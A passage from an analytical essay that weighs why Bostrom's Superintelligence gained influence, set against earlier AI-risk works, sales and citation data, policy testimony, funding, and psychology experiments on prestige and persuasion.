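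Readers also praised the two books in similar terms. Michael Vassar, SIAI's former president, called Barrat's "a *Silent Spring* for the twenty-first century", after Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström said that Bostrom's might turn out to be the most important alarm bell since *Silent Spring*. Muehlhauser called Barrat's the best book yet written on the most important problem of the century. Barrat's publishers advertise Vassar's and Muehlhauser's praise and a Huffington Post award on their page for the paperback. They don't mention a place on a bestseller list, which publishers usually do when a book has had one.

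*Our Final Invention* had a trade publisher, good reviews, a general audience and a recommendation from Musk, but it did not match the success of *Superintelligence*. This would be fairly strong evidence that Bostrom's standing or OUP's name mattered if the two books had been equally good, but several readers thought they weren't. Peter (2014), reviewing *Our Final Invention* on the Bayesian Investor Blog, found that it presented Yudkowsky's ideas in a slightly more organised but less rigorous form. He complained that Barrat showed too little curiosity about why so many AI experts disagreed, a question that had troubled Karnofsky, and so would change few minds that were already made up.

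In *Our Final Invention*, a post on Scientific American's blog network, the risk researcher Seth Baum counted only about half a chapter in Barrat's book on what anyone could do about AI risk. Bostrom gives most of the second half of his book to possible solutions. Baum had no obvious reason to be harsh, since he disclosed that he knew Barrat, that Barrat's book cited his research and that he advised MIRI without pay.

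Barrat and Bostrom share other weaknesses. Marcus objected that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, had never shown the slightest interest in acquiring resources, so he doubted that every sufficiently complex system with a goal would try to acquire them. The usual reply is that Deep Blue could only consider chess moves, whereas the argument concerns machines that can plan in the wider world. Bostrom needs that reply as much as Barrat does, so the objection can't explain why one book did so much better than the other.

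In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for a US Air Force journal, Berke directly compared Barrat's and Bostrom's books, which she listed at similar lengths of 267 and 260 pages. She described Barrat's AI as a killing machine, bent on domination or destroying the planet by accident. She thought Bostrom asked more of the reader but supplied the context and vocabulary that let both sides discuss the same questions. She introduced him as an Oxford professor and FHI's founding director, and said that his broader view suited "his academic perspective". Her essay doesn't show whether she judged the text on its merits or found breadth in it because his credentials led her to expect it.

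Although less than a year separates the two publication dates, the gap matters. In that time, Google bought DeepMind, and Hawking, Russell and Tegmark published their article, so Bostrom's publishers were selling to people who had heard much more about AI.

### A leading philosopher in a journal

David Chalmers was one of the best-known living philosophers of mind when he took up the subject, and Bostrom had no comparable fame within philosophy. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out an argument with three premises:

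1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each premise has an exception for what Chalmers calls defeaters, such as a war or a decision not to build the machines. He supports the first premise partly by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to copy its workings closely. His argument for the second relies on methods of building AI that people can keep improving, and his argument for the third on the idea that a more intelligent designer can make a proportionately more intelligent successor. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. He thought human-level AI was more likely than not to arrive by 2100, but said he would be surprised to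 see it within thirty years.

The article takes up 59 pages of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* and started an academic debate, and the journal published 26 commentaries on it. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers counted nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers among the contributors. About four commentaries wholeheartedly endorsed the idea that an intelligence explosion was likely, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven rejected it. Some contributors, including Bostrom, Goertzel and Hanson, had been discussing the subject for years, but Daniel Dennett and Jesse Prinz were from outside that circle.

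Chalmers received a better scholarly reception than Yudkowsky had, including some substantial criticism. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that if each generation of machines improves on the last by a smaller amount, intelligence may level off at a limit. Chalmers answered that he had defined each step to be at least a fixed size. His reply meets the logical objection but leaves open whether machines could keep taking steps of that size, which is also the question behind Bostrom's concept of recalcitrance. Chalmers also noted that four of the seven outright sceptics hardly engaged with his arguments.

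Chalmers had been thinking about an intelligence explosion since his student days in Indiana, came across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997, and credited his 2010 article to an invitation to SIAI's Singularity Summit the year before. His ideas did not come to him through Oxford, and without FHI there would still have been at least one respectable academic treatment of the subject. He did name Bostrom's 1998 and 2003 papers, and FHI's activities, among the few exceptions to academic neglect.

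Yet the article had no visible effect on funders. When Muehlhauser replied to Karnofsky's critique in 2012, he listed the Summit among SIAI's achievements and mentioned Chalmers as someone it had brought in. Karnofsky answered that he had followed and enjoyed the Summit, but that it was not sufficient. This is a weak test, because he was deciding whether SIAI deserved money, not whether Chalmers was right. Still, he knew that an eminent philosopher had taken up SIAI's subject, and he did not treat this as the expert support he was looking for.

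The article's limited effect may be due more to its subject than to the journal. Chalmers asked whether superintelligence was coming and what it would mean for philosophy, including whether a person could survive being copied onto a computer. He also discussed how to make a good outcome more likely, but about twelve of the commentators wrote mainly about whether such machines would exist, and only three mainly about how to handle them. A funder who agreed with all of it, including the timeline of "within centuries", would have had no pressing reason to give money. Bostrom, by contrast, told his readers that there was a problem and people should work on it now.

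### Which explanations are left

The table reduces each work to four features that *Superintelligence* had.

| Work | Author with a university post | University press | Full-length book on AI | Published in 2013–14 | Attention outside the existing community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's chapter, 2008 | No | Yes | No | No | A citation in a leading AI textbook |
| Chalmers's article, 2010 | Yes | No | No | No | Debate among philosophers and AI researchers |
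| Bostrom's papers, 2012 | Yes | No | No | No | Mainly academic |
| Barrat's book, 2013 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Major reviews; Musk |
| Armstrong's e-book, 2014 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Very little |
| Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter, 2014 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Mainly academic |
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Bestseller; Musk, Gates and Altman |

The four features can be combined in fifteen ways, counting each feature alone. A combination can't be sufficient if a less successful work had all of it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter rules out the post, the press and the date, separately or in any combination. Barrat's book rules out a full-length book, alone or with the right date. All six remaining combinations include a full-length book and at least one academic credential, either the author's post or the university press. The explanation that fits best is therefore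 that Bostrom needed both a full-length book and some scholarly authority behind it.

That conclusion is plausible, but the method can't separate the effect of the Oxford post from that of the Oxford press, because nobody in the table had a full-length book with only one of them. Readers may not have distinguished the two either, since both carried the name "Oxford". The method also can't show whether the date mattered too, because there is no comparable scholarly book from, say, 2005.

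A more serious problem is that any feature unique to *Superintelligence* would explain the whole table by itself. For example, Bostrom discussed objections and solutions more fully than anyone else on the list. If readers were responding only to that, the last row would look the same even though neither Oxford credential had any effect. OUP's marketing could also explain the result by itself.

The result also depends on calling Barrat's book a failure. It did very well by most authors' standards, and it showed that a journalist with a trade publisher could get the claims to newspaper readers and Musk's followers. The academic credential is needed to explain how a book could go beyond good reviews and make scientists and funders feel they had to answer it.

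Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who is not in the table, is another awkward case. He reached a large audience in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*, without a professorship or a university press. Miller had read parts of it years before he read Barrat, and Baum called Kurzweil by far the most prominent spokesman for the idea that AI could transform the world. Kurzweil's message was mostly hopeful, so he may have needed less authority than someone warning of a catastrophe. He also had standing as a pioneer of machines that recognise speech and text. A successful inventor might have been able to write the warning too.

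Chance alone could have produced this pattern. If none of the four features mattered and exactly one of the seven works was going to take off at random, it would be Bostrom's, the one with all four, one time in seven. That probability is far too high to rule out chance, particularly as the list contains only works that people still remember.

The most useful comparison would be Bostrom's text published in 2014 by a trade publisher instead of a university press, with his professorship still on the jacket, but there is no such case. Later books come close. Russell published *Human Compatible* with a trade publisher in 2019, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who had no academic posts, published a book with one in 2025. But *Superintelligence* had already reached the readers of both books.

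## What citations, sales, official documents and grants show

It is hard to say how many people *Superintelligence* had reached by then. The available figures come from the University of Oxford's 2021 impact statement for the UK's research assessment, which reported sales of over 250,000 copies, translations into 31 languages and an online audience of over seven million people. Because the assessment affected public funding, Oxford had every reason to give the largest numbers it could defend.

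The figure of seven million people almost certainly refers to views of Bostrom's TED talk. Oxford lists over 4.8 million views on TED's own site and over 2.2 million on YouTube, both as of October 2020, which add up to seven million. This total counts repeat viewers more than once and includes people who stopped after a minute. Bostrom gave the talk in March 2015, after Musk and Gates had spoken publicly about the danger, so some viewers may never have heard of the book.

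The sales figure is more solid. It is about a hundred times the number of copies that MIRI's 2014 e-book income could have represented. But it is a single total for more than six years, so it doesn't show whether sales peaked in the book's first autumn or stayed modest until DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in March 2016.

Oxford adds that dozens of people publicly said the book had changed how they saw AI risk. One wrote that they wanted to change fields and work on the control problem. So the book persuaded some of its readers. But the comments came from social media, and people who finish a book unconvinced have less reason to announce it, so we can't tell from the comments what share of readers changed their minds.

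### Citations

AcademicInfluence, a website that ranks scholars, gives citation counts in its entry *Nick Bostrom*. These are its counts, which carry no date, for his main works on AI and catastrophe:

| Work | Citations |
|---|---|
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | 611 |
| Survey of experts on future progress in AI, 2013 | 408 |
| *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the volume he co-edited, 2008 | 346 |
| "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", with Yudkowsky, 2014 | 206 |
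| *The Superintelligent Will*, 2012 | 140 |
| *Thinking Inside the Box*, 2012 | 105 |
| *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2003 | 95 |

The index is crude. It wrongly credits Bostrom with a paper on how fracturing fluid damages rock, lists *The Superintelligent Will* twice, and dates his 2003 paper to 2020. Indexes that cover more kinds of documents would give different totals, so only the rough proportions are meaningful.

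Academics cited the book more than four times as often as the 2012 paper that contains its two theses about goals. Bostrom held the same job when he wrote both, so his job alone can't explain the difference. The publisher, exposition, endorsers or date could explain it. Convenience may also explain part of the gap, because an academic who mentions takeoff speeds, the treacherous turn and paperclips in one paragraph can cite the book once for all of them.

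Bostrom's chapter with Yudkowsky has more citations than *The Superintelligent Will*. Academics were evidently willing to cite a text with Yudkowsky's name on it, at least when an Oxford professor co-wrote it and it appeared in a Cambridge handbook. But the chapter covers a wider subject, including the moral status of machines, so more people had reason to cite it.

Comparing citations of two works from 2008 may show whether the Oxford imprint made a difference, provided the counts stop before July 2014. Both works explain why a machine with harmless-looking goals could be dangerous. Yudkowsky's chapter was published by Oxford University Press. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, which he put online in November 2007, appeared in the proceedings of a small conference on general AI, from the specialist publisher IOS Press. Today's citation totals would be misleading because *Superintelligence*,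 published in July 2014, drew on both works and must have sent readers back to them.

Even those would not isolate the effect of the Oxford imprint. Yudkowsky (2007) posted a draft of his chapter on his website and let anyone copy it. A scholar could read the free draft, perhaps after following a link from a blog, and then cite the Oxford volume because scholars normally cite the published version.

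### Who got the credit, and whom the officials asked

Several academic works discuss or cite Yudkowsky directly, though we would expect them to mention him mainly by way of Bostrom if people had needed Oxford's backing to take him seriously. Russell's textbook cited him five years before the book came out, although the chapter it cited was in a volume that Bostrom co-edited. Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to "philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky" and describe their positions separately. In their account, Bostrom argues that the possible outcomes are so extreme that research must come first, while Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and kill everyone.

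Other writers do give Bostrom a role that Yudkowsky could hardly have filled. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes Bostrom and Russell as recent "high-profile endorsements" for a young research community. This is an odd description of Bostrom, who had been writing about superintelligence since 1998, but it suggests that by 2021 some academics thought his name gave the field credibility. Oxford's own statement doesn't mention Yudkowsky or MIRI, which is unsurprising in a document about Oxford's achievements.

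With legislators, the Oxford connection is easier to trace. The university claims influence on three groups in the British Parliament:

- Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research fellow at FHI, testified to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 24 March 2016. The committee went on to recommend a standing commission on AI, which would set principles and advise the government on regulation.
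- Bostrom testified to the House of Lords committee on AI on 10 October 2017, and FHI sent written evidence. The committee recommended more funding for doctoral places in AI, and said that applicants for research grants should show they had considered how others might misuse their work.
- A cross-party group on AI quoted Allan Dafoe, who later led FHI's work on AI governance, as saying that AI was both a national and an international issue. It recommended paying attention to both.

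In all three cases Oxford credits the evidence its researchers gave. It doesn't claim that any member of either House had read *Superintelligence*. If Oxford's statement is right, FHI reached these legislators mainly because it was a university institute whose staff a committee could call as witnesses. A university post would then have mattered more for this audience than the book's publisher or arguments.

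The recommendations are weaker evidence that anyone was persuaded. Committees hear many witnesses, and Oxford doesn't show that the members would have reached different conclusions without hearing from FHI. Many informed people could have told the cross-party group that AI crosses borders. The recommendation for more doctoral places has little to do with Bostrom's warning, since those places would train people to build AI as well as to make it safe. The recommendation on misuse is closer to FHI's interests, but Bostrom's book is mostly about what AI might do by itself, not what people might do with it.

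In October 2016, more than two years after the book came out, the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* described the idea of an intelligence explosion. It concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

Governments also had other advisers. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) reports that AI researchers and their organisations contributed to over 30 national and international AI strategies. Most of that work dealt with nearer-term problems than superintelligence, such as how to make AI trustworthy, and would probably have gone ahead even if Bostrom had written about something else.

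### Where the money went

Both institutes were growing before the book appeared. The budget of SIAI, later MIRI, roughly doubled between 2011 and 2015, and only the last of those four years came after publication. Most of FHI's growth seems to have come even earlier. Its second grant from the Martin School was worth at least twice as much per year as the first, and it started in 2012, before OUP had bought the book.

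Musk's $10 million gift was about ten times the annual budget of either institute. He promised it shortly after the Puerto Rico conference, which *Activism by the AI Community* calls a landmark. A second conference, at Asilomar in January 2017, produced a set of principles that several thousand AI researchers signed. Other groups then published more than a dozen sets of their own.

The conference would probably have taken place without *Superintelligence*, though its timing or guest list might have been different. Tegmark, Tallinn and three others founded the Future of Life Institute in the spring of 2014, a few months before the book came out. Tallinn had come to the subject through SIAI, Tegmark was about to publish his article with Hawking and Russell, and Musk, the donor, had been worrying since 2012. The book gave them a text to argue about and perhaps a reason to act that winter.

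How the institute distributed the money suggests that standing mattered. In 2015 its first round gave about $7 million to 37 projects, most of them at universities. Bostrom's proposal for a centre on AI policy, shared between Oxford and Cambridge, received $1.5 million, and a MIRI researcher received $250,000. The difference is partly because a centre costs more than a research project, but MIRI would have found it hard to propose a joint centre with Cambridge. A university can receive and spend large grants in ways that reassure a donor, even if nobody finds its researchers' arguments more convincing.

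### The book and everything else in 2014

The book came out in the middle of a run of events, any of which could have made people more interested in AI risk:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2012 | A neural network wins the main image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
| Spring 2014 | Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and a colleague publish their article |
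| 3 July 2014 | *Superintelligence* goes on sale in Britain |
| Early August 2014 | Musk recommends it; *The Economist* covers it on 9 August |
| 1 September 2014 | The American edition goes on sale |
| 22 September 2014 | Bostrom speaks at DeepMind |
| January 2015 | Puerto Rico conference, open letter, Musk's gift and Gates's remarks |
| Autumn 2015 | Bostrom appears on the BBC's *HARDtalk*, and The New Yorker profiles him |
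| March 2016 | AlphaGo wins its match in Seoul; nine days later, Cotton-Barratt testifies in Parliament |

A made-up series shows the difficulty. Suppose newspapers published 100 articles on AI risk in 2013 and 500 in 2015. The increase has to be divided between the book ($B$), Musk's public statements ($M$) and progress in machine learning ($L$):

$$B + M + L = 400$$

This is one equation with three unknowns, so it holds whether the book was responsible for all 400 extra articles or none of them. Adding the figures for 2016 and 2017 wouldn't help much, because all three causes were still operating. The sum also treats the effects as separate, when some are joint. Musk recommended the book by name, so articles about his tweet belong partly to $B$ and partly to $M$.

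Monthly figures would be better. Any increase before July 2014 can't be due to sales of the book, although Bostrom's drafts and talks were already circulating among people who worked on the subject. The most useful month is July, when British readers could buy the book and Musk had not yet recommended it. There was no such month in the United States, because Musk tweeted his recommendation about four weeks before the American edition came out. OUP presumably knows how many copies it sold in Britain that July, and that number would be better evidence of the book's own appeal than the total of 250,000.

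Translations could help separate the book's effect from that of Google's purchase of DeepMind, because the purchase was a single event and the 31 translations came out at different times. If interest in AI risk rose in each country soon after the local edition appeared, the book would be the most likely cause. Foreign publishers usually issue translations under their own names, so these editions also come closer than any English-language book to showing how Bostrom's text would have done with his professorship but a different publisher. They would still benefit from the original's fame. Oxford's statement doesn't give sales by language or year.

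Even the scholarly reception wasn't independent of the publicity. Brundage submitted his review of the book in September 2014 and finished revising it in July 2015. He praises the book for his own reasons, but the second sentence of the published version mentions that Gates and Musk had recommended it. He also mentions Bostrom's remark that his ideas had gained traction at major technology companies.

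The number of people working on the problem grew rather late for a 2014 bestseller to be the cause. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, compared with more than a thousand in 2025. Roytburg and Miller counted 510 papers on AI safety or AI ethics at twelve major conferences in 2020 and 1,871 in 2024. Language models improved greatly in those years, which is a more obvious explanation than a book published at least six years earlier. The book could still have contributed slowly, because a student who read it in 2015 might not have finished a doctorate until 2021.

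### Forums, funders and reading lists

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, attributes much of the growth to deliberate recruitment and training. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a staff member at Coefficient Giving, calls such programmes extremely impactful. Neither source is neutral, because 80,000 Hours recruits people into the field and the staff member's team has paid for many of the programmes, including 80,000 Hours.

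Sociologists with no such stake give a similar account of the channels. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the field sustains itself and spreads its ideas, focusing on web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They begin with an imaginary student who first joins a campus group, then reads books like *Superintelligence* that the group gives its members, moves on to the forums, and takes a job building language models.

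On the *Overthink* podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that newcomers to AI safety had mostly studied computer science, engineering, mathematics or statistics, with some from philosophy and physics. They would start with blogs and then read a small canon, in which she includes Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. All three authors were philosophers at Oxford, but Oxford University Press published only Bostrom's book, and trade publishers issued the other two. This is some evidence that the authors' Oxford positions, or their place in the network, mattered more than the publisher, at least once *Superintelligence* had prepared readers for the later books.

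Ahmed emphasizes money most. She doubts that the ideas would have "catapulted into public attention" without hundreds of millions of dollars from sympathetic philanthropies. Her team began its research in 2022 by examining grants from the FTX Future Fund, the foundation of the later disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. A study that starts from a funder's list of grants is likely to find that funding matters. Ahmed also names the release of ChatGPT as the main event behind the recent wave of fear, and no philanthropist funded that release to spread Bostrom's argument.

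She is a critic of the field, and so were the editors who published the study. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes the editors' view that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. Their criticism doesn't make the description of the channels wrong, since the field's supporters describe the same ones. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the channels are good.

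A university position may count for less within the network than outside it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that Ahmed's team found a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a small group with outsized influence on policy. Much of the research appeared without peer review on forums, where people quickly built on each other's posts. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world, leaving behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths. A person can earn a reputation in that world by writing good forum posts, as Yudkowsky did, while an Oxford position is more useful for dealing with people who don't read the forums.

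Roytburg and Miller's data are consistent with a close-knit field. They used keywords and a language model to sort 6,442 papers from 2020 to 2025 into safety, ethics or a mixture, then looked at who wrote with whom. Of the collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent were with another safety researcher. But the study leaves out preprints and forum posts, where Ahmed's team saw much of the exchange, and its data start too late to show how anyone first heard of the idea.

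These channels also make the sales figures harder to interpret. A funder convinced of AI risk can pay for student groups that then put *Superintelligence* on their reading lists, so some of the 250,000 copies may be a result of the spread of AI risk ideas rather than a cause. The figures may also leave out Karnofsky, who skimmed the book before its release and helped direct a fortune towards its subject.

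## Experiments on prestige and argument quality

Researchers can test the effect of prestige directly by giving readers the same text and changing only the author's name. If the names are assigned at random, any systematic difference in the readers' verdicts comes from the name. Most experiments of this kind have used academic referees, who advise journals and conferences on what to publish.

### Referees and famous names

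For *Peer-review practices of psychological journals* (1982), Peters and Ceci picked 12 published articles by psychologists at prestigious American departments, one from each of 12 well-regarded journals. They gave each article invented authors and institutions, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential, and resubmitted it to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Organizations and Markets' *Blind Review Blindly Reviewing itself* (2013) quotes the results. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognised an article. Nine articles went on to full review, and the journals rejected eight, often for "serious methodological flaws".

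This famous result is weak evidence about the effect of prestige, because Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any articles under their original names for comparison. The journals normally rejected about 80 per cent of submissions. If they had rejected articles at random at that rate, they would have rejected at least eight of the nine about 44 per cent of the time. Refereeing does involve a lot of luck. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes a test in which a leading machine learning conference sent some papers through two parallel committees. The results implied that a committee choosing again would accept only 38 to 64 per cent of the papers it had accepted the first time.

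Tomkins and colleagues ran a better experiment at a conference on web search and data mining. They split the referees at random into two groups and let only one group see authors' names and affiliations. Each of the 500 papers was assigned to two referees from each group. For a given score from the referees who could not see this information, a famous author multiplied the odds of a favourable review from those who could by 1.63, a top university by 1.58 and a top technology company by 2.10. These effects would raise an even chance of a favourable review to 62, 61 and 68 per cent respectively.

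Before the conference assigned papers, referees said which ones they would like to review, and seeing names also affected these choices. Referees who saw names asked for 19.9 papers on average, compared with 24.9 for the others, and slightly favoured papers from top universities and companies.

The multipliers may be somewhat too high. Top universities may produce better papers, and Tomkins and colleagues adjusted for quality using the scores of the referees who saw no names. Those scores measured quality only roughly, since two such referees of the same paper agreed only modestly (a correlation of 0.38). Some real differences in quality could therefore show up as effects of the name. The experiment also stopped before the final decisions, so it doesn't show how many more papers would be accepted because of a famous name.

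In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) held quality constant by using a single paper, written by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and his former student Sabiou Inoua. They submitted it to a finance journal, and referees saw only Smith's name, only Inoua's, or neither. Smith had more than 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42, according to the news report *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper's author is famous*.

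| Author shown | Referees who recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Smith, the laureate | 23% |
| None | 48% |
| Inoua, the novice | 65% |

The paper did worse under Inoua's name than with no name, so an unknown author can be at a disadvantage even compared with an anonymous one. If readers in 2011 reacted the same way to the name "Singularity Institute", SIAI might have done better by publishing its arguments anonymously. But the experiment used only one paper, and Smith had a Nobel Prize in his referees' own field, which is a bigger advantage than a philosophy professor has when writing about computers.

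An older experiment complicates the pattern. As Tomkins and colleagues recount, the economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to referees who either were or were not told who wrote them. Authors at the highest- and lowest-ranked institutions did about equally well either way. Authors at mid-ranked institutions and authors outside academia did better when referees knew who they were. This seems to count against the idea that SIAI suffered for lack of a university, but an economist outside academia may well work at a prestigious institution such as a central bank.

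Evidence from machine learning itself is less controlled. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) examined 5,027 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations, which began hiding authors' names in 2018. Scores for the most prestigious authors then fell significantly, though other things may have changed too. *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024), which surveys this literature, describes a comparison in which newcomers were about twice as common at conferences that hid names. Those conferences may also differ in other ways, but the comparison is relevant because newcomers are the people most like SIAI's staff, who were outsiders to the field they wanted to convince.

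Referees should be hard to sway with an author's prestige, because they are experts whose job is to judge the text. Many of Bostrom's readers had neither the expertise nor the duty, so his position may have counted for more with them. Referees also differ from general readers in what they like. In *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, a commentary on Peters and Ceci, J. Scott Armstrong (1982) used research on journals to draw up a mocking formula for getting published, in which authors avoid important problems, leave existing beliefs unchallenged and write unclearly. Bostrom's book did none of these things, and general readers probably liked it better for that.

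A referee gives one private verdict, while a book's readers argue about it in public for years. Over that time, critics may correct a first impression that owed too much to the author's name, or a small early advantage may grow. Suppose a book needs three people in turn to pass it on, and each does so 50 per cent of the time for an unknown author and 62 per cent of the time for a famous one. The unknown author's book gets past all three 12.5 per cent of the time, and the famous author's about 24 per cent. None of these experiments followed a text for long enough to show whether an early advantage tends to shrink or grow.

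### Two routes to persuasion

Psychologists have also varied the source and the arguments together, which referee experiments don't do. In Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, 145 students at the University of Missouri listened to a recording in favour of making every final-year student pass a comprehensive exam. The researchers varied three things:

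- Half the students heard that the exam might begin the following year, when it could affect them, and half that it might begin in ten years.
- Half heard that the recording drew on a report by a high-school class, and half that the report came from a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor.
- Half heard eight strong arguments, with statistics, and half heard eight weak ones. One weak argument was that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious job.

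The table gives average agreement in standard deviations, where higher means more favourable to the exam. Students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| When the exam might begin | Strong arguments, professor | Strong arguments, school class | Weak arguments, professor | Weak arguments, school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

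When the exam was a year away, strong arguments raised agreement by about 1.1 on average and the professor raised it by about 0.1. When the exam was ten years away, the professor raised agreement by about 0.7 and strong arguments by about 0.3. Petty and colleagues concluded that persuasion has two routes. People who have a reason to care and are able to think the matter through weigh the arguments, while others save effort by relying on cues such as the speaker's expertise.

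The students also rated how qualified the author was. The average rating was 6.8 out of 11 among those who heard about the professor and 5.7 among those who heard about the school class. The quality of the arguments made a bigger difference. Ratings averaged 7.6 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones. So readers who remember Bostrom as an impressive authority may have got some of that impression from the book itself.

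The evidence for the two routes is only suggestive. Each of the eight groups had only about 18 students, and the finding that the professor mattered more when little was at stake was barely statistically significant. Still, Chaiken (1980) had found something similar with likable and unlikable speakers. In a later study, summarised in Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, celebrities in an advertisement swayed people who did not expect to choose that kind of product soon, while those who expected to choose one responded to the quality of the claims.

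Chaiken's high-stakes readers responded to whether a message contained six arguments or two. Petty and colleagues objected that anyone can notice the number of arguments without thinking about them. The objection also applies to books, because a long book with many references looks thorough to someone who has only flicked through it. In practice, then, exposition can also work as a cue.

Johnson and Eagly later argued that different research traditions meant different things by "involvement". The dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* calls earlier results "somewhat unstable" and suggests that having a stake in a subject makes people fair-minded only when they know little about it. Its two experiments gave this idea some support.

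For most people in 2014, superintelligence was like the exam ten years away, not the one next year. Even readers who accepted the danger usually thought it was decades off, and little in their lives depended on whether Bostrom was right. The theory predicts that Bostrom's Oxford professorship or Musk's recommendation would have swayed them more than the details of the argument.

A billionaire could either weigh the argument carefully or rely on the prestige of its source. Musk had already invested in DeepMind, so he had reasons to consider the argument carefully. Another rich technologist might have come across *Superintelligence* as one of twenty books that friends had recommended that year. Wealthy people have the means to act on an idea even when they don't have time to check it.

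Funders don't fit either description neatly. The students who agreed with a professor about a distant exam were saving effort, but Karnofsky paid attention to other people's standing as part of thinking carefully, and did extra work to find out why experts had said so little about AI risk.

Because AI researchers knew the technology and the argument threatened the value of their work, the simple version of the theory predicts that they would have judged the argument on its merits and ignored Oxford's prestige. According to the dissertation, people who know a subject well may instead judge a new argument by what they already believe. The researchers who dismissed the book as philosophy may have done this, or they may have read it fairly and found it weak.

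Petty and colleagues also cite a review that found that changes of mind last longer and predict behaviour better when arguments produced them. Tallinn and Karnofsky spent years directing money towards work on AI risk. Their persistence is some evidence that the arguments had convinced them, though people who have publicly committed money to a cause have other reasons to stay with it.

### Prestige as a position in a network

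A prestigious university can help an idea spread even if nobody is impressed by the university's name. *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* (Morgan, Economou and colleagues, 2018) showed how this could happen in computer science, where people carry ideas from the department that trained them to the one that hires them.

The study first mapped where 5,032 academics had trained and where they worked, covering all 205 departments in the United States and Canada that awarded doctorates in computer science. Half of these academics had trained at just 18 departments, and only 12 per cent worked at a more prestigious department than the one that trained them. The study measured a department's prestige by its success at placing graduates in other departments.

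Next, they checked whether hiring spreads ideas. They used publication titles to trace five research topics and found 241 cases of a department taking one up. In 88 of these, the department had hired somebody who already worked on the topic. For four topics, this happened more often than chance would explain. For the fifth, deep learning, hiring accounted for 35 per cent of cases, against an expected 34 per cent.

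Then they simulated the spread of an idea through the hiring network:

1. One department adopts the idea.
2. Each link from that department to one that has not adopted it gives the idea a single chance to pass along, with probability $p$. A better idea has a higher $p$.
3. Each new adopter gives its own links the same chance, and the process continues until an idea stops reaching new departments.

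The researchers ran this many times for every department and for different values of $p$. Very good ideas usually spread widely wherever they started, except from the least prestigious departments. Weaker ideas spread much further when they started near the top, because those departments had sent graduates nearly everywhere. Morgan and colleagues then combined quality and prestige in one number:

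$$p^* = \frac{-p}{\log(1-d)}$$

Here $d$ is 0.1 for the most prestigious tenth of departments, 0.2 for the next tenth, and so on. Ideas with the same $p^*$ spread about equally far. Suppose an idea from the top tenth has a 2 per cent chance of passing along each link. An idea from the fifth tenth would need a chance of about 13 per cent to spread as far, and one from the ninth tenth would need about 44 per cent. If the idea from the top tenth had a 5 per cent chance, one from the ninth tenth could not match it, because it would need a chance above 100 per cent. These figures are rough, since the researchers chose the formula to fit their simulations.

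When Morgan and colleagues also let ideas jump occasionally between departments that hiring didn't connect, the least prestigious departments did a little better and the top ones kept most of their advantage. The simulation gave no extra weight to ideas from prestigious departments, so all of this advantage came from position in the hiring network. Morgan and colleagues think the real advantage may be larger, because people also tend to rate work from famous institutions more highly.

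SIAI did not train doctoral students, so it had no place in a hiring network like this one, while FHI could reach other universities through Oxford. But hiring was probably a minor channel for Bostrom's ideas before 2014. FHI was a small institute in a philosophy faculty, and deep learning, the topic closest to his book, spread much as it would have without any special effect of hiring. SIAI was well placed among technology investors, so a similar model of how ideas reach rich donors might give SIAI the advantage.

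### Experiments with warnings about AI

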